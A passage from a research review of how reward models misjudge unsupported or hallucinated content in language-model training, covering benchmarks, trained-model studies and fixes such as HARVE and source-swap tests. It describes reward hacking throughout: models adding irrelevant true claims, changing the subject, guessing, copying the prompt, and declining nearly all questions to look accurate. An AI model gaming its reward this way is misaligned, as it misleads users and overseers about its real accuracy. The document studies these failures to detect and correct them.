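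RewardHackBench has no group of ordinary pairs from which to calculate Δ, and the result depends on what is used instead. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 77% on made-up sources and 60% on hedge stripping. It was 62% when the edit left out one element of a legal test and 87% when it replaced the answer with disclaimers. Δ for made-up sources is therefore about −15 points if omissions are the comparison and about +10 if disclaimers are. At most, these results show that some unsupported content is harder for reward models than other faults, and some is easier.

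### Why larger reward models don't always do better

The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat both 8-billion-parameter models on made-up sources and hedge stripping. The two 8-billion models, built on Llama 3 or 3.1, differ by 12 points on average. Public reward models differ in preference data and training method as well as size, so ranking them by size does not isolate its effect.

When Malik and colleagues kept the data the same and moved from 8 to 70 billion parameters, Factuality scores rose by 5 to 8 points. That is a real gain, but smaller than the 8 to 13 points between their two collections of preference data. (The scores are the best over several training runs, and they tried fewer settings for the large models.)

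Training methods can matter even more in small models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares several ways to train a reward model from the same language models. On the Factuality subset, the standard method scored 37.5% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 27.6%, close to guessing, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Another method scored 51.0% with the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. The type of reward model may also affect how much size helps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that, across several benchmarks including RewardBench 2, scalar reward models gained little from growing to 70 billion parameters, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Those are overall scores, and factual accuracy may scale differently.

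### Long answers with one wrong detail

RewardBench 2 includes some long answers with errors deep in the text. In one item about cricket, a rejected answer correctly explains that each team gets two innings in a Test match, then invents a limit of 90 minutes per innings. But the published score is one figure for the whole subset, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls as answers get longer or errors get rarer. RewardHackBench keeps lengths equal, so a reward model can't simply pick the longer answer. This also excludes a common situation in training, where the response with the invented detail is often the fuller one.

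The chat pairs in RM-Bench, an older benchmark, set a correct answer from GPT-4o against a version with factual errors inserted. In the hard set, the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed. Liu and colleagues ran their eight reward models on the benchmark before any editing. Seven got between 17% and 33% of the hard chat pairs right, and the eighth, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, got 55%. Several of those seven got more than 80% of the made-up-source pairs right when the responses matched in length.

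Some of these failures are debatable, because a detailed answer with a small mistake can be more useful than a very short correct one. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard chat items as probable label errors for this reason. Even if every flagged label is wrong and was counted against them, those seven reward models would still rank less than half of the remaining pairs correctly. The added detail appears to raise a response's score more than the error lowers it.

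### Facts newer than the reward model

A reward model has no record of events after its training data ends, so a true report of a recent election and an invented one may look equally plausible to it. Neither RewardBench 2 nor RewardHackBench separates recent facts from old ones, so their scores don't measure how much accuracy falls with time. The labels also become outdated. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both marked a true claim as inaccurate because it was newer than their training data, a reward model built on a newer language model would lose a point for judging the claim correctly.

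Stricter instructions don't solve this. One principle in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tells judges to rank any response with an invented detail below one without, whatever their style or length, and to treat "implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations". That is sensible for its example, a claim that a software update gave the iPhone 6s Plus a 10x zoom. But a judge with no source will in practice treat unfamiliar claims as unsupported, so the rule would also penalise true claims that are recent or obscure.

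### True claims that nobody asked for

Neither test compares a focused answer with the same answer plus irrelevant true statements. In RewardHackBench's off-topic pairs, the off-topic response answers a different question entirely, and scores on these pairs range from 43% to 96%. Its citation-inflation pairs are closer to this comparison because many of the added cases are real, but they are cited as support they don't provide.

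Amatya and colleagues call true statements that don't help answer the question filler claims. FactGRPO, the reward behind the off-topic biographies they examined, includes a term for relevance, but the term contributes so little that a filler claim receives as much reward as one that answers the question. A language model can therefore raise its reward by adding easy facts. More careful fact-checking doesn't remove the problem, because even a perfect fact-checker would pass every one of them.

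## Results on models trained against a reward

Benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so they can't show whether a reward model still ranks responses correctly after a language model has learned to score well with it. Testing this requires pairs of responses from the trained model and its base model. No published study appears to sort such pairs by unsupported content and report agreement for each group. *RAG-Reward* comes closest, but its win rates don't establish agreement. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies that compare the average rewards of trained and base models or show how a model's responses change after training.

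### Training for helpfulness adds unsupported claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how training on general preferences affects the biographies a model writes. They had a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 70B write four responses to each of about 20,000 instructions and rate how well each one followed the instruction. They then used DPO to train the model towards the responses it had rated higher. They also built a factuality reward, which checks each fact in a response and returns the share that are correct. The table gives FActScore's counts for 183 biographies.

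| Training | Supported facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Then DPO on instruction following | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Then DPO on factuality | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| Then DPO on both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |

Training on instruction following added 3.5 supported facts and 8.2 unsupported ones to the average biography. About 70% of the added facts were unsupported, compared with 56% of the facts in the original biographies. On general factual questions, however, the same training added slightly more supported facts than unsupported ones, and precision rose by 3 points. A model probably runs out of facts sooner when writing about little-known people, so pushing it for more detail makes it invent more.

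On general instructions, which did not include the biography prompts, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's responses 72.9% of the time. A judge of overall quality would probably agree with the reward on many biographies too, and a test that used such a judge would count the reward's rankings of those pairs as correct.

Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment with substitutes for the unreleased reward models. Training on instruction following lowered biography precision by 2.3 points, almost the same as the original 2.4. They could not reproduce the claim that adding the factuality reward does not reduce helpfulness. In their replication, the full FLAME model won 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model, compared with the published 51.2%, although the different reward models and a newer judge may explain some of the difference.

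### Five rewards score one another's models

A second experiment by Amatya and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five factuality methods, then scored the resulting models' responses with each method's reward.

Only one of the five, FAITH, has a separately trained reward model. It learned from labels that count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. KnowRL and FactGRPO use formulas that combine the results of automatic checks. FLAME and FactAlign have implicit rewards. (FactAlign's training method, KTO, resembles DPO but labels single responses as good or bad.)

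| Reward | Type | Base model's average | Its own model's average | Highest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | implicit | 1.13 | 1.04 | base model, 1.13 |
| FactAlign | implicit | −1.15 | −1.10 | FactAlign, −1.10 |
| KnowRL | formula | −0.392 | −0.388 | FLAME, −0.342 |
| FactGRPO | formula | −1.000 | 0.028 | FactGRPO, 0.028 |
| FAITH | learned | 3.85 | left out | FLAME, 6.01 |

Each reward has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Amatya and colleagues divided the FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH rewards by response length. They left out FAITH's own responses because these were often a single word, which makes a score per word meaningless.

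FLAME's reward gave the base model's responses a higher average score than those of FLAME's own model, a statistically significant difference. KnowRL's reward scored its own model and the base model almost equally. The KnowRL and FAITH rewards both scored the responses of FLAME's model highest, though the difference was not statistically significant for FAITH. FLAME's model did not improve significantly over the base model on any of the study's four benchmarks.

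The apparent strong preference of FactGRPO's reward for its own model comes from a formatting rule and has nothing to do with facts. The formula gives −1 to any response that lacks a required reasoning format. The other models never learned the format, so all their responses got −1. FactGRPO's model used it in 83% of its biographies, and each of these scores higher than any other model's response, regardless of content. This resembles the earlier example of a reward model that always picks the trained model.

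These averages can't be converted to agreement, because FLAME's reward could score the base response slightly higher on most prompts or much higher on a few. But Amatya and colleagues have released their data and checkpoints, so a tester could compute which response in each pair the reward scores higher and sort the pairs by their share of unsupported claims. The main thing the tester would still need is a reference judge.

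The experiment is a weak test of heavy optimisation, because most of the change came before the reward was involved. FAITH first fine-tunes the model on short reference answers, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and training on the reward left it at 3. Across the methods, the reward stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points after supervised fine-tuning. FactGRPO was trained for only 400 steps, 11% of the published number. This short run raised biography precision from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a reported rise from 25.9% to 47.1% in the published run. A test of a reward's effect should therefore compare the trained model with the supervised checkpoint, not with the model from before both stages.

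### How extra true claims raise a reward

FactGRPO's formula shows why filler claims raise its reward. For a response with T claims, S of them supported, the released version is

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + 0.1\,w$$

where w is 1 if a language model prefers the response to a reference response, and 0 otherwise. The published formula also has a term for the number of supported claims, but the released settings give it a weight of zero.

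Even without that term, the formula rewards quantity. Adding one supported claim changes the first term by

$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}-\frac{S}{T+1}=\frac{T+1-S}{(T+1)(T+2)}$$

which is always positive because S can't exceed T. The answer "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" has one supported claim and scores 1/2. If the model adds nine true statements about other bridges, the score rises to 10/11, or 0.91. Both answers have perfect precision, and the first is the better answer to a question about the opening date.

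Removing the 1 from the denominator would solve only part of the problem. Under plain precision, S/T, the nine extra claims would not raise the score of a perfect answer, but they would raise the score of any answer with a mistake. An answer with one supported and one unsupported claim has a precision of 50%. Adding nine supported claims raises this to 91% without correcting the mistake.

The formula can also reward guessing. If a claim has probability p of being supported, adding it raises the expected value of the first term whenever

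$$p > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

The untrained model's biographies averaged 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6, which gives a threshold of about 0.42, so adding a claim with a 50% chance of being wrong still raises the expected reward. The threshold is lowest for the subjects the model knows least about, so guessing raises the expected reward most on those subjects.

An abstention with no claims gets 0 from the first term and at most 0.1 overall. Amatya and colleagues found responses that scored much higher by changing the subject. When the model had no information about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and got 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and got 0.67. These responses come from a run without the relevance term, but that term is too small to make an abstention score higher than they did.

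For each method that answers at length, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues found that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of such claims, which they describe as reward hacking, but their figures don't show that training produced more of them. FactGRPO was at the bottom of the range, with such claims in 36% of its biographies. Its biographies averaged 1.1 of these claims, against 1.4 for the untrained model. On general factual instructions, FactGRPO averaged more than the untrained model, 4.4 against 4.0. All these counts are probably too high because the automatic relevance check is unreliable. The model hardly exploited the reward formula in this short training run, though it might do so much more in a full-length one.

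### Rewarding support alone

If a reward depends only on whether claims have support, a model can increase it by making fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested this by training two small models on the same 4,000 prompts with different rewards. Half of the prompts came with a source document. The support reward was 1 if a language model found no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the response, and 0 otherwise.

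Completeness was measured with a checklist for each prompt. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists. An answer that covers all the required points earns 0.8, and optional points supply the rest. In the table, grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, averaged over four benchmarks, and coverage is the average checklist score.

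| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Half support, half coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |

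Rewarding support alone nearly doubled grounding on Qwen3-4B but cut coverage by about a quarter, and it cut coverage by more than half on the DeepSeek model. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, responses became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

Shorter answers pass the strict rule more easily, so some of the gain in grounding may not reflect more reliable claims. If every factual sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, Qwen3-4B's original grounding rate would imply a chance of about 91% per sentence. Cutting the answer from 16.0 sentences to 11.7 would then raise grounding to about 0.32, which would account for a little over half of the measured gain. For the DeepSeek model, the same calculation predicts 0.50, close to the measured 0.51. These are rough estimates, because sentences aren't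 independent and the four benchmarks differ in difficulty. But they fit the finding that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than grounding or coverage did.

The support-only reward can give a nearly empty answer a perfect score, as can a judge who considers only support. However, improving grounding doesn't have to reduce coverage. With equal weights on support and coverage, the DeepSeek model kept nearly all of the gain in grounding, and its coverage was higher than before training.

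Developers have seen models satisfy support checks in other ways. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a reward based on a detector that checks whether a source document supports a response. The model trained against this reward started copying its prompt word for word. A copy of the source is fully supported, so a test that measured only support would count the reward's preference for the copy as correct.

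Rewarding only coverage fails in the opposite way, by increasing unsupported content. In the coverage-only runs on Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without an unsupported sentence fell by more than half. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, customer-support agents trained to cover the facts in a human operator's reply matched its intent well but produced substantially more hallucinations than agents trained only for precision.

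Whether a model abstains also depends on whether its reward distinguishes abstentions from wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) tested a reward with only two values, one for a correct answer and one for everything else, so a wrong guess scored the same as an admission of ignorance. Training with this reward gave the highest accuracy of the methods compared, but the resulting model hallucinated often and stopped abstaining.

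KnowRL's reward favours abstention over a wrong answer, but how often the trained models abstained depended heavily on the training settings. In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model declined 97% to 100% of questions by the end. In a fifth run, which combined an initial supervised stage with a lower learning rate, it declined about 0.2%. The reward gave the same credit for abstaining in every run, so a trained model's behaviour can't be predicted from the reward formula alone.

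The checkpoint that KnowRL's developers released shows how a model can appear more factual by declining more questions. On a set of 500 questions, the share it declined rose from 10% to 93% after training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### What GPT-4 marked as reward hacking

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compared responses from before and after RLHF and marked which of the later ones were reward hacking. They fine-tuned several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each against a reward model built from human preferences. GPT-4 read each prompt with the trained model's response and classed the response as hacking if it met any of three criteria:

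- It contained a lot of irrelevant information.
- It refused a harmless request out of excessive caution.
- It repeated the same idea extensively.

None of these criteria covers truth or evidence. One response in the paper counts as hacking because it answers a question about the best soil for a cactus, then drifts off topic to explain how to move a succulent outdoors. A response that stayed on topic but invented a soil requirement would count as normal. The hacked responses therefore can't stand in for responses with unsupported content, although the two groups probably overlap.

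GPT-4's labels matched those of two human annotators on 97.5% of 200 responses. The annotators were looking for the same kinds of behaviour as GPT-4, so the agreement is evidence that GPT-4 applied the criteria as people would, but not that the criteria catch invented details. For summaries, Miao and colleagues could not get reliable labels from a simple GPT-4 prompt, so they looked for outliers in a reward model's internal representations instead.

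The study's main finding is that a quantity the researchers call energy loss rose during training in every model, and rose most in the responses marked as hacking. To calculate it, they add up the absolute values of the numbers entering the language model's final layer, subtract the same sum for the numbers leaving it, and average the result over the tokens of a response. Given how GPT-4 chose the responses marked as hacking, the measure may detect irrelevance, caution and repetition but not invented content.

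The win rates are more informative about ranking. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised checkpoint at intervals during training. With ordinary training, the win rate fell sharply in the later stages. By the end, on helpfulness prompts, a model trained with the researchers' method beat the supervised version of Llama 3 8B in 72% of comparisons and the ordinarily trained version in 76%. In GPT-4's judgement, ordinary training had apparently left the model no better than the supervised version.

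If the reward model kept preferring the trained responses, as training is meant to ensure, its agreement with GPT-4 on trained-versus-base pairs must have fallen during those later stages. This is the best indication so far that reward models rank such pairs less accurately as training continues, but it doesn't show how much of the decline involved unsupported content.

### Does higher agreement give a better trained model?

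Researchers measure agreement to predict what a reward model will do in training. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) was an early challenge to the idea that agreement predicts this. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models for factuality, relevance and completeness for different numbers of steps, which gave a range of accuracies, then used them to train small T5 language models. The best language models came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

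This result is now mainly of historical interest, and the evidence for it was weak. Other reward models graded the trained language models, and the one that graded factuality was 77.8% accurate. The most accurate factuality reward model used in training reached 77%, so the grader was barely more accurate than the model whose errors it was meant to reveal. Both accuracies were measured by classifying a fixed test set, not by ranking the trained models' own responses.

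Razin and colleagues gave a clearer explanation a year later. Their theory concerns reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses that the language model might write. They prove that the time training needs to raise the true reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

with other factors held fixed. If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound, which is why even a reward model with a perfect ordering can teach slowly. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation should weaken this effect, because it stretches small gaps.)

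To test the theory, the researchers used a large reward model as the true reward and trained five smaller ones on its preferences. The smaller models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the language model. The researchers also compressed the true reward to make a perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
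| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All training pairs from the language model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the language model | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the language model | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward, and a combination of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The exact values mean little because they rest on only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had designed to be accurate and slow.

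Low accuracy matters more in longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models, and Razin and colleagues warn that it can eventually fall. Accuracy also matters more in best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the language model. There, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores.

The last two columns of the table matter most for choosing test pairs. The reward model in the third row looks like the best of the three imperfect ones when judged on other models' responses, but it is the worst on the responses it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this profile trained models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

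Lin and colleagues found a related problem when the preferences were right. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, they paired biographies written with the help of retrieved documents with biographies the model had written from memory. The retrieval-assisted biographies were more accurate on average (55% precision against 39%), so preferring them was usually correct. Yet after DPO on these pairs, the model's own precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, and the number of unsupported facts per biography rose from 24 to about 35. The model had apparently learned to write as much detail as the documents would support, without having the documents. When both responses in each pair came from the model's own memory and FActScore picked the winner, precision rose to 41.6%, compared with 37.9% for a model fine-tuned on its own biographies.

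*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors do little harm in training or even help. It therefore weights errors by their likely damage, aiming to predict training results better. Across several model families, the weighted measures usually correlated better with the trained model's performance than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) avoids the mismatch between benchmark and training by checking the reward against an answer key on all 25,600 answers the model writes in each training run. The reward is an estimated probability that an answer is correct. Its calibration error, the typical gap between those probabilities and the share of answers that were correct, was 0.074, against 0.141 for a comparison judge built on the same language model. The reward also ranked answers to the same question better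 than the judge did. Its average never rose above the model's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

The better reward improved the trained model only partly. In many groups of answers, neither reward gave a useful training signal, so the better ranking affected only a minority of updates. The same method could test rewards on unsupported content if a claim-by-claim check replaced the answer key, but the check's errors would then be counted as the reward's errors.

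## Finding and correcting the cause of wrong rankings

Two reward models can have the same agreement rate and need different repairs. One may ignore the source text, while the other uses it but prefers long answers. A test for a particular cause changes only one thing in a comparison pair and checks whether the scores change as they should.

### The reward model neglects the source

The source-swap test keeps the question and both responses the same but edits the source passage so that it supports the other response. Suppose the passage gives 1890 as the year the Forth Bridge opened. Response A is "It opened in 1890" and response B is "It opened in 1898". The tester scores both responses with the reward model, changes the year in the passage to 1898, and scores them again. A should score higher before the change, and B should score higher after it.

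The tester should watch the gap between the two scores, because editing the passage changes the prompt, and that can raise or lower both scores together. Let d be A's lead with the original passage and d′ its lead with the edited one. Then

$$\text{fixed preference for A} = \frac{d+d'}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of the source} = \frac{d-d'}{2}$$

If d = 3 and d′ = 2.5, the reward model has a fixed preference of 2.75 for one response, and the source moves the gap by only 0.25 either way. That preference may come from style or, with a famous bridge, from what the reward model learned in training. A reward model that ignores the source always gets exactly one of the two rankings right, so its plain accuracy is 50% even though it never gets both right. The share of swaps with both rankings right is therefore a better measure.

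The edit itself needs checking. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a paper on questions that require several passages, changes one claim in one passage. It accepts the edit only if the original text does not support the new answer and the edited text supports the new answer but not the old one. Of 7,276 attempts, 71% passed. *CUE-R* (2026), which studies how retrieved evidence affects a system's answers, also removes and duplicates passages. Both changes are useful for testing reward models. After a removal, the reward model should rank an abstention above an answer. Duplicating a passage adds length but no evidence, so the ranking should not change.

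The best-known study of this problem, *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each layer of a language model. The researchers trained a reward model on human preferences between chatbot replies and found that little of its attention went to the context, meaning the conversation before the reply. But the reward model didn't clearly favour the reply over the context. Depending on the layer, the context got 5% to 22% of the attention, the reply got 6% to 20%, and two formatting markers got 60% to 89%.

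In a more informative second experiment, Dou and colleagues deleted increasing amounts of the context, starting from the beginning, and measured the reward model's accuracy on the same pairs. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it gone, 68.5% with 90% gone and 61.8% with 97% gone. With a tenth of the context, the reward model kept 84% of its advantage over guessing, which shows that ordinary preference data does little to train a reward model to use most of its prompt. But the last tenth often contains the user's latest request, and the researchers found that relevant information tends to come near the end. The result therefore doesn't show that a reward model would overlook a decisive passage in the middle of a long document.

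They also edited the context by hand so that a good reply no longer suited it, and the reward stayed high. This is close to a source swap, but they give only a handful of examples and no count, and they measure one reply's score instead of the difference between two replies' scores.

The correction, AttnRM, adds two terms to the reward model's training loss. One rewards attention to the parts of the context that a language model has marked as relevant, and the other penalises attention concentrated on a few of those tokens. On summaries, a language model trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons with one trained on a standard reward model and lost 29%. On requests for help, it won 38% and lost 22%. The reward model's accuracy on preference data from other sources rose by only about 2 points, to 60.7%. None of these results measures faithfulness separately from other aspects of quality.

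### Training on pairs that require the source

A more direct remedy is to train on pairs that a reward model can't rank correctly without reading the passages. For RAGferee, Coman and colleagues built 4,000 such pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, each paired with ten short web passages. Several open models answered each question, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the answers. The preferred answer addresses the question and makes only claims the passages support, while the rejected one misses the question or makes unsupported claims. In a tenth of the pairs, a needed passage is missing and the preferred response declines to answer.

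The largest RAGferee model, with 24 billion parameters, scored 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. The paper's abstract describes this as a 15.5-point gain over reward models with at least 70 billion parameters, but 15.5 points is the lead over Skywork-Reward 27B, which scored 59.7%. The 70-billion-parameter SFRJudge scored 51.4%, but on a stricter measure, so its score isn't directly comparable.

Nearly half of the 15.5-point gain comes from one of the eight splits, unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 23% to 82%. Accuracy also rose slightly on answerable questions, so the reward model didn't just switch to preferring refusals. On faithfulness, accuracy rose by 10 points for questions and 14 for summaries, which is encouraging because the summaries contain natural errors. On completeness, it hardly changed for questions and fell by 4 points for summaries.

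When Coman and colleagues trained the same models without the passages, the 24-billion-parameter model scored only 56.9%. This suggests that the passages made the difference, though the researchers also stopped using the factuality labels to choose the pairs in that run. The amount of data mattered less, since the RAGferee models already did better than every earlier model in the comparison when trained on 1,000 pairs.

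On RAG-RewardBench the order reversed. RAGferee models scored 59% to 63%, and four general reward models scored 67% to 74%. The researchers then removed the source texts from the benchmark:

| Reward model | With sources | Without sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| RAGferee 24B | 61.5% | 67.9% |
| RAGferee 14B | 63.1% | 69.2% |

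The general reward models lost only about 4 points when the sources were removed, so they can reproduce most of the benchmark's labels without them. Coman and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mostly measures general preferences. That is plausible, but the RAGferee models may have improved without the sources because they apply the rule they were trained on too rigidly when sources are present. Removing a source can't distinguish these explanations because it leaves open which response should win, but swapping the source could, since the right answer would then be known in both versions.

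### Length

Splitting the pairs by which response is longer shows whether length is causing the wrong rankings. The usual correction is to balance the training pairs so that length no longer predicts the preferred response. The largest reported gain comes from LegalRewardBench, where Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B with DPO on different mixtures of pairs.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on LegalRewardBench |
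| --- | --- |
| None | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| ContextualJudgeBench and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8% |
| ContextualJudgeBench and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The gain from 59.3% to 84.9% is less decisive than it looks, because every row uses a rewritten version of the benchmark and the same Ministral-8B model produced the new text for training and testing. A model trained on the balanced pairs has therefore already been trained on the kind of pairs used in the test, unlike a model trained on the original pairs.

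The rewriting also gave reward models a way to rank test pairs correctly without using the passages. It replaced needless refusals with confident answers from general knowledge, so almost every refusal left in the test is the preferred response. A reward model could rank up to 242 of the 280 test pairs (86%) correctly by preferring any refusal and penalizing the style of the general-knowledge answers. The results don't show whether Ministral-8B learned to do this.

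Pairs that nobody rewrote give a fairer test. On ContextualJudgeBench, Ministral-8B scored 56.8% untrained and 73.7% after training on that benchmark's training pairs and the original legal ones. With the length-balanced legal pairs instead, it averaged 72.0% over three runs. Training helped a great deal, but balancing the lengths added nothing measurable. Nor did it remove the preference for short responses. After balanced training, the model was right on 96% of the question-answering pairs that test conciseness and 50% of those that test completeness. (The summed log-probabilities used for scoring there favour short responses anyway.)

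A convincing experiment would train one reward model on balanced pairs and another on unbalanced ones, then test both on natural pairs of similar length that include both needless and justified refusals.

### Confident tone

To test for this cause, a tester removes a caveat that the evidence requires, such as "likely", and checks that the score falls. It is just as important to check that the score falls when the tester adds "possibly" to a claim that the source fully supports, because a reward model that gives higher scores to caveated claims regardless of the evidence passes only the first test.

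RewardHackBench covers the first half with pairs in which one response has had its hedges removed. Its closest match to the second half is a set of pairs in which legal disclaimers replace the answer in one response. GRM-Llama-3.2 ranked 99% of the disclaimer pairs correctly and 21% of the hedge-removal pairs. A model that simply preferred direct responses would produce the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues correct this with HARVE, which edits a scalar reward model without retraining it. HARVE changes only w, the weights that turn the final hidden state h into a reward.

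1. They find the three or four kinds of professional fault that the reward model ranks worst, using about 20 training pairs of each. Hedge stripping was among them for all eight reward models.
2. For each kind, they keep only the pairs that the reward model got wrong.
3. In each of these pairs, they subtract the good answer's hidden state from the faulty one's. They average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v for that fault.
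4. They combine the directions into one subspace, and find the part of w that lies in it. If P is the projection onto the subspace, that part is Pw.
5. They subtract a multiple α of that part:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Step 2 matters because the fault lowers the score in the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Averaged over all pairs, the shift has almost no component along w (cosine −0.05), so there is very little to remove. The cosine is +0.24 when the average includes only the misranked pairs.

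The value of α determines what the edit does. Since v lies inside the subspace,

$$w_{\text{new}}\cdot v = (1-\alpha)\,(w\cdot v)$$

At α = 1, the average shift in the misranked pairs no longer affects the reward, so good and faulty answers would tie on average. The good answer scores higher on average only when α is above 1. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so HARVE penalizes these faults as well as removing the reward for them. At 2.50, an average lead of 1 for the faulty answer becomes a deficit of 1.5.

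| Reward model | α | Targeted faults | Other faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% |
| InternLM2-reward 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM 8B | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% |
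| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% |
| InternLM2-reward 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% |

The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted faults, but the figures for the eight models average 24.0. One of the two numbers is wrong or uses a different weighting, though the gain is large either way. Fine-tuning the reward models on the same pairs, mixed with general preference data, raised the average from 62% to only 70%, compared with 86% for HARVE.

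The paper doesn't give a separate score for hedge stripping after the edit, but a lower limit follows from its averages. GRM-Llama-3.2's mean score on hedge stripping and two other faults, with 70 test pairs each, rose from 64.8% to 89.5%. Even if the model scored 100% on the other two, its score on hedge stripping must have risen from 21% to at least 69%.

There were also smaller losses. The researchers write that all eight reward models improved on the other faults, but three got worse, by 0.4 to 1.9 points on average, with larger drops in some categories. Two models lost almost 5 points on polished answers that contained errors. On the hard set of RM-Bench, GRM-Llama-3.2 lost 7 points on mathematics and the smallest Skywork model lost 7 on code. Overall RM-Bench results improved for seven of the eight models. The largest gains were on chat pairs that compare a concise correct answer with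 a detailed wrong one, where RM-Mistral rose from 17% to 54%. However, the researchers also considered RM-Bench results when they chose α, so the benchmark isn't an independent test of side effects.

Some directions are also based on very little data. FsfairX's direction for citation inflation comes from three misranked pairs. None of the pairs adds an unnecessary caveat to a well-supported claim, so an edited reward model that favours caveats everywhere could still score well.

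### Unfamiliar subjects

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, traced overrating to a mismatch in what models know. They scored each prompt's unfamiliarity by having the pretrained model underlying the reward model write two responses and counting the false facts in them. They then compared the average predicted reward with the true reward at each level of unfamiliarity.

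Their standard reward model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on biographies and plot summaries that GPT-3.5 had written. FActScore supplied the labels, +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. GPT-3.5 had written many true statements that Llama 2 had no means of recognising as true, so the training data included high scores for such statements. The reward model therefore learned to give unfamiliar material high scores, and the less familiar the subject, the more it overrated the response.

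In a simpler experiment on trivia and exam questions, Kang and colleagues changed only the labels on unfamiliar training examples. When those examples were all correct answers, the reward model scored unfamiliar test answers as correct, whether they were or not. When the training examples were all incorrect answers, it scored unfamiliar test answers as incorrect.

That suggests a correction. The conservative reward model uses the same prompts and labelling, but Llama 2 7B writes the training responses itself. On subjects it doesn't know, it mostly invents, so unfamiliar material mostly gets low scores. The researchers trained language models against both reward models and measured the share of true facts in their responses:

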